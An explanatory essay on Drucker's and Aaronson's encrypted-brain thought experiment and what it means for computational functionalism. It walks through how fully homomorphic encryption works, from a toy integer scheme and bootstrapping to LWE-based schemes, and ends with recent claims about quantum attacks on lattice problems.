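# Would an Encrypted Brain Simulation Be Conscious? Homomorphic Encryption and Computational Theories of Mind

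## The question and the view of mind it tests

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer carry out any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer takes in encrypted data, called ciphertexts, and produces a ciphertext of the answer. Turning that answer into plaintext, the readable form, requires a secret key, which the computer does not have. Cryptographers wanted FHE so that people could have medical records or other private files processed on somebody else's computers without revealing the contents. FHE also raises a problem in the philosophy of mind.

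Suppose a computer program emulates a whole human brain. The program runs under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and the only key is in another galaxy. Nobody in this galaxy can, in a feasible time, distinguish the machine's state at any moment from random bits. Does any consciousness arise here? In this discussion, "consciousness" and "experience" mean the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to have a headache or taste coffee.

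The case challenges computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Supporters of that view normally accept that the emulated brain is conscious when the program runs on readable data (the plain run). The encrypted run gives the same results to anyone who has the key. Without the key, though, nobody can read any thoughts from the machine. Its data look like noise, and it is hard to say what would make it a mind remembering a holiday rather than a mind with toothache, or no mind at all.

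### Where the thought experiment comes from

Craig Gentry (2009) devised the first FHE scheme and published it in a conference paper, *Fully homomorphic encryption using ideal lattices*, and in full in his doctoral thesis at Stanford. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos had suggested in 1978 that such encryption might be possible, but they could not find a secure scheme, as Gentry recounts in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who attended the 2009 conference, wrote in a travel report, *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, that Gentry's proposal might turn out to be the biggest cryptographic breakthrough in decades.

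Andy Drucker, then Aaronson's student, proposed the encrypted brain a couple of years after Gentry's discovery. Aaronson brought it to a wider audience in August 2014 with a talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, at an IBM research centre. He posted the text on his blog on 25 August, with a warning that the talk was for entertainment only. In the talk he called the encrypted brain perhaps his favourite thought experiment of its kind, credited Drucker with inventing it, and asked whether a computation that looks to everyone in our galaxy like "a reshuffling of gobbledygook" would be silently producing your consciousness.

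Aaronson used the case again in 2016, briefly and without naming Drucker, in *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to the physicist Roger Penrose. He restated it in 2022 while answering a reader in the comments under a blog post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. There he stated the condition on observers precisely: they cannot, in polynomial time, distinguish the program's state from a uniformly random sequence of bits. The post itself discusses a different case, which Aaronson credits to Daniel Gottesman, in which a woman uploads her own brain into the encryption to read encrypted emails.

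People often mistakenly credit the thought experiment to Aaronson alone, although he named Drucker in both 2014 and 2022. The mistake is understandable, since most readers met the case through Aaronson. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025), which argues at length that encrypted minds can be conscious, also credits only him.

### Why a simulated brain might be conscious

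Functionalism is the thesis that a mental state's role makes it the state it is. Pain, for instance, is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and efforts to make it stop, regardless of what the system is made of. Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that the roles that matter are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces this narrower thesis to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and attributes much of the confusion in the literature to writers who conflate the two. The difference matters here because a non-computational functionalist can say that encryption preserves the computation but disturbs the roles that define mental states.

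The encryption question tests only the strong form of computationalism. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes strong computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational system, from weak computationalism, the view that cognitive science must describe minds in computational terms. A weak computationalist can treat computer models of the brain the way meteorologists treat computer models of storms, as descriptions of something that is not itself a computation. They then have no particular reason to expect a brain simulation to be conscious, whether or not it is encrypted.

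Holders of the strong view have several reasons, some better than others, for accepting that a brain simulation could be conscious. One is that a digital computer could seemingly simulate everything in physics. If no digital computer could reproduce a brain's behaviour, jessicata argues, physics would have to include hypercomputation, and we have little reason to believe in processes that solve problems no ordinary computer can solve even with unlimited time. This argument supports the claim that a simulated brain would behave like the original, but leaves open whether it would feel anything.

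The replacement argument goes further. Imagine that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so that your behaviour never changes. If the end product is not conscious, your experience must have disappeared along the way, and jessicata, following the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that it must have done so either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that a single chip among billions ended your experience, while a gradual loss would produce, halfway through, a person who has lost half their experience but sincerely reports that everything is as vivid as ever. Most people find neither believable. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* summarises Chalmers's companion argument, "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), which says that if the replacement preserves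 causal topology, the pattern of which part acts on which, then you could not detect even a radical change in what you feel.

This is a strong argument, but it depends on the condition about causal topology. Each chip takes the place of a neuron and affects the same neighbours. Encryption is a different kind of change, because it turns each bit of the emulated brain into a long ciphertext and each elementary step into a large amount of arithmetic. A functionalist who believes in simulated minds because of the chip argument is therefore not yet committed to believing in encrypted ones.

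Another argument appeals to fairness. Aaronson, reporting in 2016 what his colleagues in computer science would say, describes the Turing test as a plea against discrimination. On this view, if a machine eloquently begs for mercy, what it is made of is no better a reason to ignore it than the colour of a person's skin. An encrypted brain's words come out as ciphertext, so no one in this galaxy could understand its plea. The argument therefore applies here only through the key holder, whatever its force in the ordinary case.

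Some people doubt that even the unencrypted simulation would be conscious. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes Ned Block's homunculi-headed robot, in which tiny agents inside the head do the work of neurons. Many people doubt that such a robot would feel anything. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) explains that, on this theory, a perfect functional simulation may lack experience altogether. For someone who already rejects consciousness in the unencrypted simulation on such grounds, the encrypted version is at most another illustration of the same objection.

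The encrypted brain, however, isolates the role of computational organization, which those older disputes tend to blur. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) defines computational functionalism as the view that computational organization determines consciousness, and it separates this view from the question of whether digital machines can be conscious. Someone could reject computational functionalism and still hold that digital machines can be conscious, provided that the hardware met some further condition. The plain run and the encrypted run can take place on the same model of computer, so if only one is conscious, the hardware cannot be the reason. In that case, either the two runs differ in computational organization, or organization does not determine consciousness.

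### Implementation, supervenience and efficient computation

A physical system *implements* a computation when it carries that computation out. An abacus and a pocket calculator both implement the addition of 7 and 5. Each passes through states that stand for the numbers, in an order that matches the steps of the sum, and ends in a state that stands for 12. Philosophers disagree about exactly how the beads must relate to the numbers for the abacus to implement the sum. This disagreement is harmless for an abacus but less so for the encrypted run, where the link between the machine's states and the emulated brain's states depends on the key.

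The mental *supervenes* on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Newspaper photographs are a familiar parallel. Two prints with the same dots of ink in the same places cannot show different faces, although two quite different patterns of dots may show the same one. jessicata writes the claim as a function. Let P be the set of possible physical states of the universe and M the set of possible mental states; then supervenience gives a function

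h : P → M

that assigns to each physical state exactly one mental state. Nothing in this says that the physical causes the mental, only that the one never varies without the other. Nor does it say that anybody could work out the value of h.

A problem is *efficiently computable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size n (such as n² or n³, but not 10ⁿ). For example, opening a bicycle lock with n dials takes about n moves if you know the combination, but you may have to try 10ⁿ settings if you don't. That is ten thousand settings for four dials, and too many for anyone to try for a hundred. In cryptography, a security parameter λ, which fixes the length of the keys, takes the place of n. According to Gentry, generating keys, encrypting and decrypting must each take a number of steps polynomial in λ, while an attacker limited to polynomial time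 must do no more than negligibly better than guessing. "Negligibly" means that as λ grows, the attacker's advantage falls below 1/λᵏ for every constant k.

When Aaronson writes that the machine's state is indistinguishable from random bits, he means that no observer with limited time could tell the two apart. The ciphertexts are not random, and someone with an astronomical amount of time could try every possible key. (Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that observers are limited in this way, but no proof.) The mental might therefore supervene on the machine's physical state even if no one without the key could efficiently compute which mental state it was. People who discuss the case disagree about whether this is a curiosity or a serious difficulty for physicalism.

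### How the case differs from earlier ones

Philosophers were arguing about simulated minds long before FHE. Aaronson's 2014 talk lists some of the standard cases. In one, each person on earth simulates one neuron of your brain by passing slips of paper, and producing one second of your thought takes several years. In another, a lookup table much larger than the observable universe stores your response to every sequence of stimuli your senses could receive. His essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) has others: you make a backup of yourself before a dangerous climb, or travel to Mars as a fax, and must then decide what to do about the original. Those last two are puzzles about identity, in which the copy is assumed to be conscious and the question is whether it is you.

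The paper-passers are a slow and unlikely way to simulate a brain, but an observer with a wiring diagram could follow a signal from one person to the next and say what the simulated brain was doing. The lookup table gives the right answers without doing the thinking when someone asks, so a functionalist can reply that it does not carry out the right computation. That reply is not obviously available for the encrypted brain, because FHE carries out every step of the original computation in order. As *Representation biases* (2025) describes it, each step produces a new encrypted representation, which would decrypt to the representation at the corresponding step of the original. The paper is concerned with how scientists study brains and artificial neural networks by looking for readable patterns in their activity, and it uses FHE to show that a system can compute something without any such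 pattern.

The encryption has to be homomorphic so that the simulation can run while encrypted. When a reader asked Aaronson about this requirement in 2022, he replied that otherwise the encrypted person and the encrypted emails in Gottesman's case would just sit there without interacting. A brain scan stored on an encrypted disk is a record, and few people think records have experiences.

Somebody wrote the emulation, encrypted its starting state and ran it, and the key holder can obtain correct results that nobody knew beforehand. A rock gives no such results when a philosopher assigns the steps of a computation to its jostling molecules. The older cases lack this combination of deliberate design, correct output and unreadable data, which makes it hard either to deny that a real computation is going on or to point to where it is. The example is remote, because nobody can emulate a human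 brain. *Representation biases* also remarks that FHE is too slow for many ordinary uses, but neither obstacle affects the principle.

### Experience, its content, and who could find out

Discussions of the encrypted brain easily confuse questions that have different answers. One is whether there is any experience. Drucker's case raises this question, and a yes or no would answer it.

*What fixes the content of the experience, if there is one?* A person might be confident that the machine is conscious but have no idea what makes it conscious of a red apple. In the plain run, a natural candidate is that certain values in memory represent the activity of the visual cortex and the program treats them accordingly. In the encrypted run, the same values exist only under encryption, and identifying them requires something further, such as the key, the history of how the programmers set the machine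 up, or the mathematical structure of the ciphertexts. It is an open question whether any of these can fix the content, and a bad answer may weaken a confident claim that the machine is conscious at all.

Someone with the key could find out whether an encrypted brain simulation is conscious at least as well as anyone can find out about a plain simulation. Anyone else would have to break the encryption, which is infeasible in practice, but their failure would not settle whether the simulation has experiences. People in the fifteenth century had headaches even though nobody could detect them by examining a living brain. Those people could complain of their headaches, whereas the encrypted brain can complain only to someone with the key. Concluding that the simulation has no experiences because people without the key cannot detect any requires an extra premise that ties the existence of an experience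 to what some observer could efficiently detect, and that premise needs its own argument.

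## How a computer calculates on data it cannot read

Ordinary encryption needs three procedures: one to make keys, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. FHE adds a fourth, evaluation, which does the computing. In the form that Gentry gives them, the four work like this:

- Key generation takes the security parameter λ and produces a secret key sk and a public key pk.
- Encryption takes pk and a message m and produces a ciphertext c. It makes random choices along the way, so the same message has a great many possible ciphertexts.
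- Evaluation takes pk, a description of a function f, and ciphertexts c₁, …, cₜ, and produces a new ciphertext.
- Decryption takes sk and a ciphertext and produces a message.

The public material that evaluation needs is the evaluation key. The scheme is correct if, whenever c₁, …, cₜ encrypt m₁, …, mₜ,

Decrypt(sk, Evaluate(pk, f, c₁, …, cₜ)) = f(m₁, …, mₜ)

In other words, someone with the secret key gets from the encrypted run the answer that a plain run would have given.

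A scheme can also satisfy this condition trivially, if evaluation only attaches the description of f to the ciphertexts and decryption opens them and then computes f. Gentry rules this out by requiring that an evaluated ciphertext be no longer than a fresh one and take no more work to decrypt, however complicated f is. Cryptographers call this property compactness. The encrypted brain depends on it because, under the trivial scheme, the machine in our galaxy would simulate nothing, and the key holder would have to run the whole brain after the package arrived. With a compact scheme, all the work that grows with the length of the simulation happens on the machine without the key.

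### From a brain to additions and multiplications

XOR and AND, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any function that a computer can calculate on inputs of a fixed length. XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, which is addition modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0). AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is multiplication. The other usual gates can be built from these: NOT x is 1 + x, and x OR y is x + y + xy. *On the Security of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Encrypted Computing* (Breuer and Bowen, 2014) points out that an entire logic circuit can therefore run on encrypted bits once a scheme has encrypted versions of addition and multiplication.

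Take a very crude neuron that fires when at least two of its three neighbours fired a moment ago. Let a, b and c be 1 for a neighbour that fired and 0 for one that did not. The neuron's new state is then

ab + bc + ca (mod 2)

If all three neighbours fired, the products sum to 3, which is 1 modulo 2. If exactly two fired, one product is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum is 1. If fewer than two fired, every product is 0, and so is the sum. This neuron takes five gates. A realistic neuron, with voltages stored to many binary digits, would take thousands of gates but no new kind of operation.

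Let xₜ be the list of bits that describe the emulated brain at time t. A large circuit F computes the next state, xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ), and the simulation runs F repeatedly, using each output as the next input. When the data is encrypted, the outputs are ciphertexts of the same form as the inputs, so the machine can compute one time step after another without anyone decrypting in between.

A program needs more computation in this form. A program for a neuron might ordinarily reset the voltage if it has passed a threshold and let it leak away otherwise. A machine that cannot read the voltage cannot choose between these branches, so it computes both and combines them. If s is the encrypted bit that records whether the neuron passed the threshold, each bit of the new voltage is s·(reset) + (1 + s)·(leak). Gentry notes that for similar reasons evaluation has to process every input, and the programmer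 has to fix the size of the output in advance. The increase in work is modest by the standards of the theory, since a program that takes T steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, becomes a circuit with at most a constant multiple of T log T gates.

### A toy scheme with 101 as the key

The easiest scheme to work through by hand comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, who built FHE out of ordinary whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, choose a small random number r and a large random number q, and compute

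c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt, divide by p, keep the remainder, and check whether it is odd or even:

m = (c mod p) mod 2

Taking the remainder removes pq, and what is left, m + 2r, is odd exactly when m is 1. Cryptographers call this leftover the *noise* of the ciphertext. It is the ciphertext's distance from a multiple of p. (Dividing by a wrong odd number also leaves a remainder, and so also gives a bit, but not reliably the right one.)

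Let p be 101, with remainders running from 0 to 100. The bit 1, with r = 3 and q = 7, becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714. The bit 0, with r = 2 and q = 5, becomes 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. The machine receives 714 and 509, and adds and multiplies them like any other numbers. Someone with the key would find the following:

| Ciphertext | Where it comes from | Remainder | Decrypted bit | Correct bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
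| 714 | encryption of 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 509 | encryption of 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,223 | 714 + 509 | 11 | 1 | 1 (XOR) |
| 363,426 | 714 × 509 | 28 | 0 | 0 (AND) |
| 259,486,164 | 363,426 × 714 | 95 | 1 | 0 (AND) |

The sum decrypts correctly because the two noises add up to 11 and everything else is a multiple of 101. The encryption procedure also produces 1,223 for the bit 1 when r = 5 and q = 12, so the sum looks like any freshly encrypted bit. In the product, every term is a multiple of 101 except 7 × 4 = 28. An odd number times an even number is even, as AND requires.

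The last row decrypts to the wrong bit because the noise, which should be 28 × 7 = 196, is larger than the key. Division therefore takes out one more 101 and leaves 95. Since 101 is odd, removing it turns an even number into an odd one, and the 0 becomes a 1. The machine multiplied correctly, and nothing in its memory shows that the hidden bit has changed.

Van Dijk and colleagues actually take remainders between −p/2 and p/2. Under that rule, 196 leaves a remainder of −6 and decrypts correctly, but only by luck. Multiplying three copies of 714 fails under both rules. The noise is 343, which leaves a remainder of 40, so the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1, the correct value of 1 AND 1 AND 1.

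Noise can spoil the answers, but without it anyone could find the key, p. Encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, such as 505 and 707, and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers would immediately give the key, 101. The noisy versions, 509 and 714, have no common divisor except 1. Recovering p from near-multiples is called the *approximate greatest common divisor problem*. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that anyone who could efficiently break their basic scheme could also solve this problem efficiently, and they know of no efficient method for numbers of the right size. This kind of proof covers the contents of the ciphertexts, not everything an onlooker could notice about the machine. The near-multiples also let people encrypt without knowing p. The key holder publishes a long list of encryptions of 0, and a sender adds the message bit to the sum of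 a random selection from the list.

A secure version needs far bigger numbers. Gentry suggests noise of λ binary digits, a key of λ² digits and a multiplier q of λ⁵ digits. For λ = 100, that means 100 digits of noise, a key of 10,000 digits and a ciphertext of about ten billion digits, so each encrypted bit of the emulated brain takes up more than a gigabyte. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers with Shorter Public Keys* calls the original scheme's public key too large for any practical system. Even numbers this large allow little computing, because multiplying two ciphertexts roughly adds the lengths of their noises, so each further level of multiplication doubles the length. After six levels the noise has 6,400 digits, and after seven it has 12,800, which is longer than the key. Six levels would cover only a small part of the first millisecond of a brain simulation. A scheme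 with such a limit is called *somewhat homomorphic*.

### Bootstrapping

The key holder could remove the noise by decrypting every ciphertext and encrypting it again, but in Drucker's case the key is in another galaxy. Gentry solved this by having the machine carry out the decryption itself, under encryption, which made full homomorphism possible.

Decryption is a function like any other. It takes the bits of the secret key and the bits of a ciphertext, and returns a message bit. Programmers can therefore write it as a circuit D of additions and multiplications. Suppose a ciphertext c contains the bit m and its noise is close to the limit. Suppose also that the key holder, before leaving, encrypted the secret key bit by bit and put the results into the evaluation key. In the toy scheme, 101 is 1100101 in binary, so the evaluation key would contain seven ciphertexts, which encrypt 1, 1, 0,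 0, 1, 0 and 1. (A key as small as 101 leaves no room to run the procedure in practice.) The machine then does the following:

1. It takes the bits of c, which are in its memory for anyone to see, and encrypts each of them with the public key.
2. It feeds these, together with the encrypted bits of the secret key, into the circuit D, and evaluates D gate by gate.
3. It obtains a new ciphertext. By the correctness condition, this encrypts the output of D on sk and c, which is m.

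The new ciphertext therefore contains the same bit as the old one, but its noise comes only from the freshly encrypted inputs and the gates of D. The old noise is gone because decryption removes noise, and D ran inside the outer encryption. During the procedure, m is under two layers of encryption. D removes the inner layer while the outer one stays on, so m is never in readable form. If D is shallow enough to leave room for one more gate, the machine can compute a gate, refresh the result, and repeat these steps indefinitely.

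Gentry illustrates this with a jeweller who makes her workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes because she expects them to steal. The gloves stiffen after a minute, before a worker can finish a ring. So she has the worker put the first box inside a second, which already contains the key to the first. The worker uses the second box's gloves to unlock the first and continue assembling the ring.

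A ciphertext has to be refreshed before its noise grows large enough to make it decrypt incorrectly. In the toy example, the noise in 363,426 is only 28, so refreshing it would give a clean encryption of 0, the correct bit. After one more multiplication, the ciphertext decrypts to 1, and refreshing it would give a clean encryption of the wrong bit.

The integer scheme cannot quite evaluate its own decryption. Dividing by p means multiplying two very long numbers, which takes more levels of multiplication than the noise allows. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore use a trick of Gentry's called squashing. The key holder publishes a long list of fractions, a secret few of which add up to very nearly 1/p, ignoring even whole numbers. Whoever produces a ciphertext multiplies it by every fraction on the list in advance, so decryption only has to add up the products from the secret few. Security now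 also depends on nobody being able to find out which fractions those are.

Bootstrapping makes the machine evaluate decryption circuits, which have no counterpart in the unencrypted run. To add two bits of the emulated brain in Gentry's basic construction, the machine evaluates two whole decryption circuits and one addition.

### A key that encrypts itself

An evaluation key of this kind contains the secret key encrypted under its own public key. The usual definitions of security cover only messages that do not depend on the secret key. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *SoK*, show with a simple example that a scheme can meet these definitions and still be insecure when it encrypts its own secret key. Any secure scheme can be altered so that, if the message is the secret key, the encryption procedure outputs it unchanged. The altered scheme is as secure as the original until someone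 encrypts the secret key with it.

*Circular security* is the assumption that a scheme remains secure after its encrypted key has been made public. Gentry thought the schemes that violate it tended to be contrived, and he knew of no attack that used the encrypted key against his own scheme. Fifteen years later, Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan still describe the lack of a proof as embarrassing. The only fully homomorphic schemes they know of that avoid the assumption use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. They propose a conjecture, circLWE, that would imply the security of several leading schemes, so that cryptographers have one clear statement to attack or prove.

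Fixing the depth of the circuit, meaning the number of successive levels of gates, before the computation starts makes it possible to avoid the assumption. One method uses a chain of keys. The evaluation key contains the first secret key encrypted under the second public key, the second under the third, and so on, and each refresh moves the data to the next key. No secret key is encrypted under its own public key, but the chain has to be as long as the circuit is deep. Another method uses parameters large enough to keep the noise below the limit at the planned depth, so it needs no bootstrapping. Schemes used in this way are called *leveled*, and the best known are BGV, BFV and CKKS, named after their inventors' initials. Fillinger (2012) describes how such schemes keep the noise down, either by switching to a smaller modulus as the computation proceeds or, in a later design, without switching.

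For the encrypted brain, the choice determines whether the simulation has a maximum length. If each time step contained 30 successive multiplications and the programmers wanted 10,000 steps, they would have to provide for 300,000 levels, and the simulation would stop after using them all. Only a simulation that can run indefinitely needs circular security, unless the programmers use one of the schemes built from obfuscation.

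### Learning with errors

Most current schemes have abandoned near-multiples of a hidden number and rest on a different problem, *learning with errors* (LWE). The secret is a list s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Everyone can see a table A of random numbers and the list

b = As + e (mod q)

in which e is a list of small random errors. The task is to find s from A and b. In another version the task is only to tell b apart from a list of random numbers.

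Wallden, in *Lecture 17*, gives an example with four unknowns and q = 17:

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8

13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16

6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + s₄ ≈ 3

9s₁ + 5s₂ + 9s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 9

The secret (0, 13, 9, 11) fits these equations because it makes the left-hand sides 7, 0, 3 and 8, each within 1 of the number on the right (16 and 0 are 1 apart modulo 17). If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them by the elimination method taught at school. That method fails here because multiplying one equation and adding it to another also multiplies and adds their errors, and after a few rounds the combined error can be any number from 0 to 16.

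With four unknowns, a computer can try all 83,521 possible secrets, but with several hundred there are far too many to try. Regev, who introduced the problem in 2005, explains in *The Learning With Errors Problem* (2010) why cryptographers trust it. Any method that solved random LWE puzzles would also solve the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can feasibly solve those cases.

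LWE can hide a bit using the same numbers. The sender multiplies the row (14, 15, 5, 2) from the first equation by the secret, which gives 7, and adds an error of 1. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds 8, which is about half of 17. The ciphertext is the row followed by the result, which is 16 for the bit 1 and 8 for the bit 0. The key holder subtracts 7, gets 9 or 1, and rounds to the nearer of 8 and 0. To anyone without the secret, the last number looks as random as the rest, provided that the sender uses a new row for every bit.

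In *SoK*, Joye (2022) describes TFHE, a scheme of this form, and gives 630 as a typical row length. At 32 bits per number, one encrypted bit takes up about two and a half kilobytes, compared with more than a gigabyte in the integer scheme. Adding two ciphertexts entry by entry adds both the hidden bits and the errors. Multiplication is more complicated and increases the errors faster. Noise and bootstrapping therefore play the same role in LWE schemes as in the toy scheme.

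### One value at a time, or thousands together

TFHE encrypts each value in its own ciphertext. The certFHE Community KB, a technical wiki, explains that schemes in this family refresh the ciphertext after every operation. This is practical because the refresh step, called bootstrapping, is fast in these schemes.

Decrypting an LWE ciphertext means subtracting a sum that depends on the key and then rounding, and rounding is awkward to do with additions and multiplications. TFHE therefore uses a table of answers, arranged as if around the rim of a wheel. (Formally, the entries are the coefficients of a polynomial, and multiplying by a power of X shifts them along.) The machine first turns the wheel by an amount that it can read from the ciphertext. It then goes through the 630 bits of the secret key, and the wheel has to turn by a further known amount for each bit that is 1 and stay where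 it is for each 0. The machine has these bits only in encrypted form, so each time it prepares both the turned wheel and the unturned one, and uses the encrypted bit to select between them. At the end the right answer is at the front of the wheel, still encrypted, and the machine extracts it. The result is under a different key, so the machine uses a second set of encrypted key material to bring it back to the original one. TFHE used in this way therefore again involves a circle, in which two keys encrypt each other.

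If the table contains f(m) in place of each rounded message m, the refresh also applies f without extra computation. Joye calls this programmable bootstrapping, and it suits networks of neurons well. The machine adds up a neuron's weighted inputs, which takes little computation, and then works out the neuron's response to the total while refreshing it. Typical parameters limit the table to six or seven binary digits of precision.

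Joye, who works at the encryption company Zama, reports times for artificial neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. On a personal computer, a network 20 layers deep took 0.17 milliseconds on readable data and 115.52 seconds on encrypted data, nearly 700,000 times as long. A machine with 96 virtual processors cut the encrypted time to 17.96 seconds. These figures are from 2022 and the networks were tiny compared with a brain, but they give an idea of how much gate-by-gate encryption slows down a computation.

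Other schemes pack thousands of values into one ciphertext. BGV does this with whole numbers, and CKKS with approximate real numbers. Kholod, Polyakov and Schlottke-Lakemper (2024) explain the CKKS method in *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption*. The programmer converts a list of numbers, such as the voltages of many neurons, into a polynomial using a relative of the Fourier transform. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, and the list can have up to half as many entries as each polynomial has coefficients. With 32,768 coefficients, a single multiplication updates 16,384 voltages. Since the conversion mixes every entry into every coefficient, no part of the ciphertext corresponds to any one neuron.

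The machine can also rotate the list, moving every value by the same number of places so that neighbouring values can be combined. It has to build every other operation from addition, multiplication and rotation. Division, for instance, takes repeated approximation. Testing whether a voltage has passed a threshold is also awkward, because addition and multiplication can only produce polynomials, and no polynomial jumps abruptly from 0 to 1. TFHE can do this test with a table during a refresh.

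Kholod and colleagues used CKKS to simulate a quantity carried by a steady flow. The computer calculated each moment's encrypted state from the previous one, just as an encrypted brain simulation would. They conclude that encrypted simulation is possible but still very slow for many purposes, and that its errors need to be monitored.

In BGV and the toy scheme, decryption removes the noise completely as long as the noise has stayed within bounds. In CKKS, the noise mixes with the last digits of the data and some of it remains after decryption, so the correctness condition holds only approximately. A tiny difference in voltage can decide whether a neuron fires, so after enough time steps a brain encrypted under CKKS might have different thoughts from the same brain simulated without encryption. For the two runs to agree at every step, the simulation has to use exact arithmetic, with whole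 numbers under BGV or bits under TFHE.

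## What an encrypted run hides and what it leaves visible

Anyone standing next to the machine can copy its whole memory, including the ciphertexts, the public key, the evaluation key and usually the program. Cryptographers use a game to state exactly what such an observer cannot do:

1. A challenger generates the keys and gives the observer the public key and the evaluation key.
2. The observer chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
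3. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts m₀ or m₁ accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The observer guesses which message it contains.

A blind guess is right half of the time. The scheme has *semantic security* if, for every observer limited to polynomial time,

|Pr(the guess is right) − ½| is negligible in λ

Under an equivalent definition, whatever an efficient observer can work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could work out almost as well without the ciphertext.

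The guarantee is strong because it holds even when the observer chooses the messages. They could choose two complete brain states, one from a person with toothache and one from the same person at breakfast, and still be unable to tell which one the ciphertext contained, despite knowing every bit of both. Encryption has to be randomized for this to work. If a message always gave the same ciphertext, the observer could encrypt both brain states with the public key and see which result matched. The two messages must also have the same length, because a ciphertext reveals roughly how long its message is. An observer could therefore estimate the size of the emulated brain's state.

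Watching the run does not help either, because an observer who copied the starting state could carry out the entire run themselves. The machine computes every later ciphertext from the first ones using only public material.

Semantic security does not require ciphertexts to look random. Adding the word "ciphertext" to the front of every ciphertext would leave a scheme just as secure. Under schemes based on learning with errors (LWE), however, a freshly encrypted brain state does look like random numbers to anyone without the key. Aaronson's condition, that nobody can efficiently tell the program's state from random bits, fits this case well, but it is too strong for a memory that also holds intermediate results. In the toy scheme, a memory containing 714, 509 and 1,223 has an obvious pattern, since the third number is the sum of the other two. Anyone who knows the program can check that each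 number follows from earlier ones.

### Hidden information is still information

An observer with unlimited time could work out an encrypted bit by running the public encryption procedure on 0 and on 1 with every possible random choice until one result matched the ciphertext. Only one bit can produce a match, apart from rare failures, because decryption has to be correct.

In the toy scheme, two ciphertexts are enough to determine the key and both hidden bits. An observer might know that the key has seven binary digits, as 101 does, and that the noise is at most 7. The ciphertext 714 could then be a 1 under the key 101 (remainder 7) or a 0 under the key 89 (remainder 2). The second ciphertext, 509, leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 89, which rules that key out, and 101 is the only key that fits both numbers. With numbers this small, anyone can find the key by trial. With a key of 10,000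 digits, the ciphertexts still determine the answer, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it. A one-time pad uses a random key as long as the message, and its ciphertext fits every possible message equally well, so no amount of computing would reveal the right one.

### The assumptions behind the security

Nobody has proved, without assumptions, that any FHE scheme is semantically secure. If P = NP, meaning roughly that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, an observer could efficiently find the random choices behind a ciphertext. A proof of security without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Cryptographers can prove that a scheme is secure if some other problem, usually LWE or a relative of it, is hard.

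For about a week in April 2024, that assumption looked doubtful. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a quantum algorithm that would solve LWE in polynomial time for certain ratios between the modulus and the noise. It would also have estimated the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. In *That IACR preprint*, Aaronson (2024) called this an extremely big deal if correct, because the best factor previously reached in polynomial time was exponential in n. *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the FHE library OpenFHE, noted that BGV, BFV and CKKS were closer to the claimed range than TFHE. Then Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen wrote in a note, reproduced in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024), that he did not know how to fix the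 bug and that the claim about LWE did not hold.

Others have tried since. *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a replacement for the faulty ending, but it works only if the algorithm is given an extra number about each run and other conditions are met. In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely linked to lattices. Critical errors had been found within two weeks, according to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026).

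A result of 30 November 2026 looks sturdier. The AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices and credits the findings to unreleased versions of its Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems. In plain LWE the table of numbers A is entirely random, but in the structured versions (ring-LWE and module-LWE) a few random rows determine the rest, which makes encryption much faster. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm is quasi-polynomial if the parameters grow in a certain way, so its running time rises faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The main claims also have a published formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

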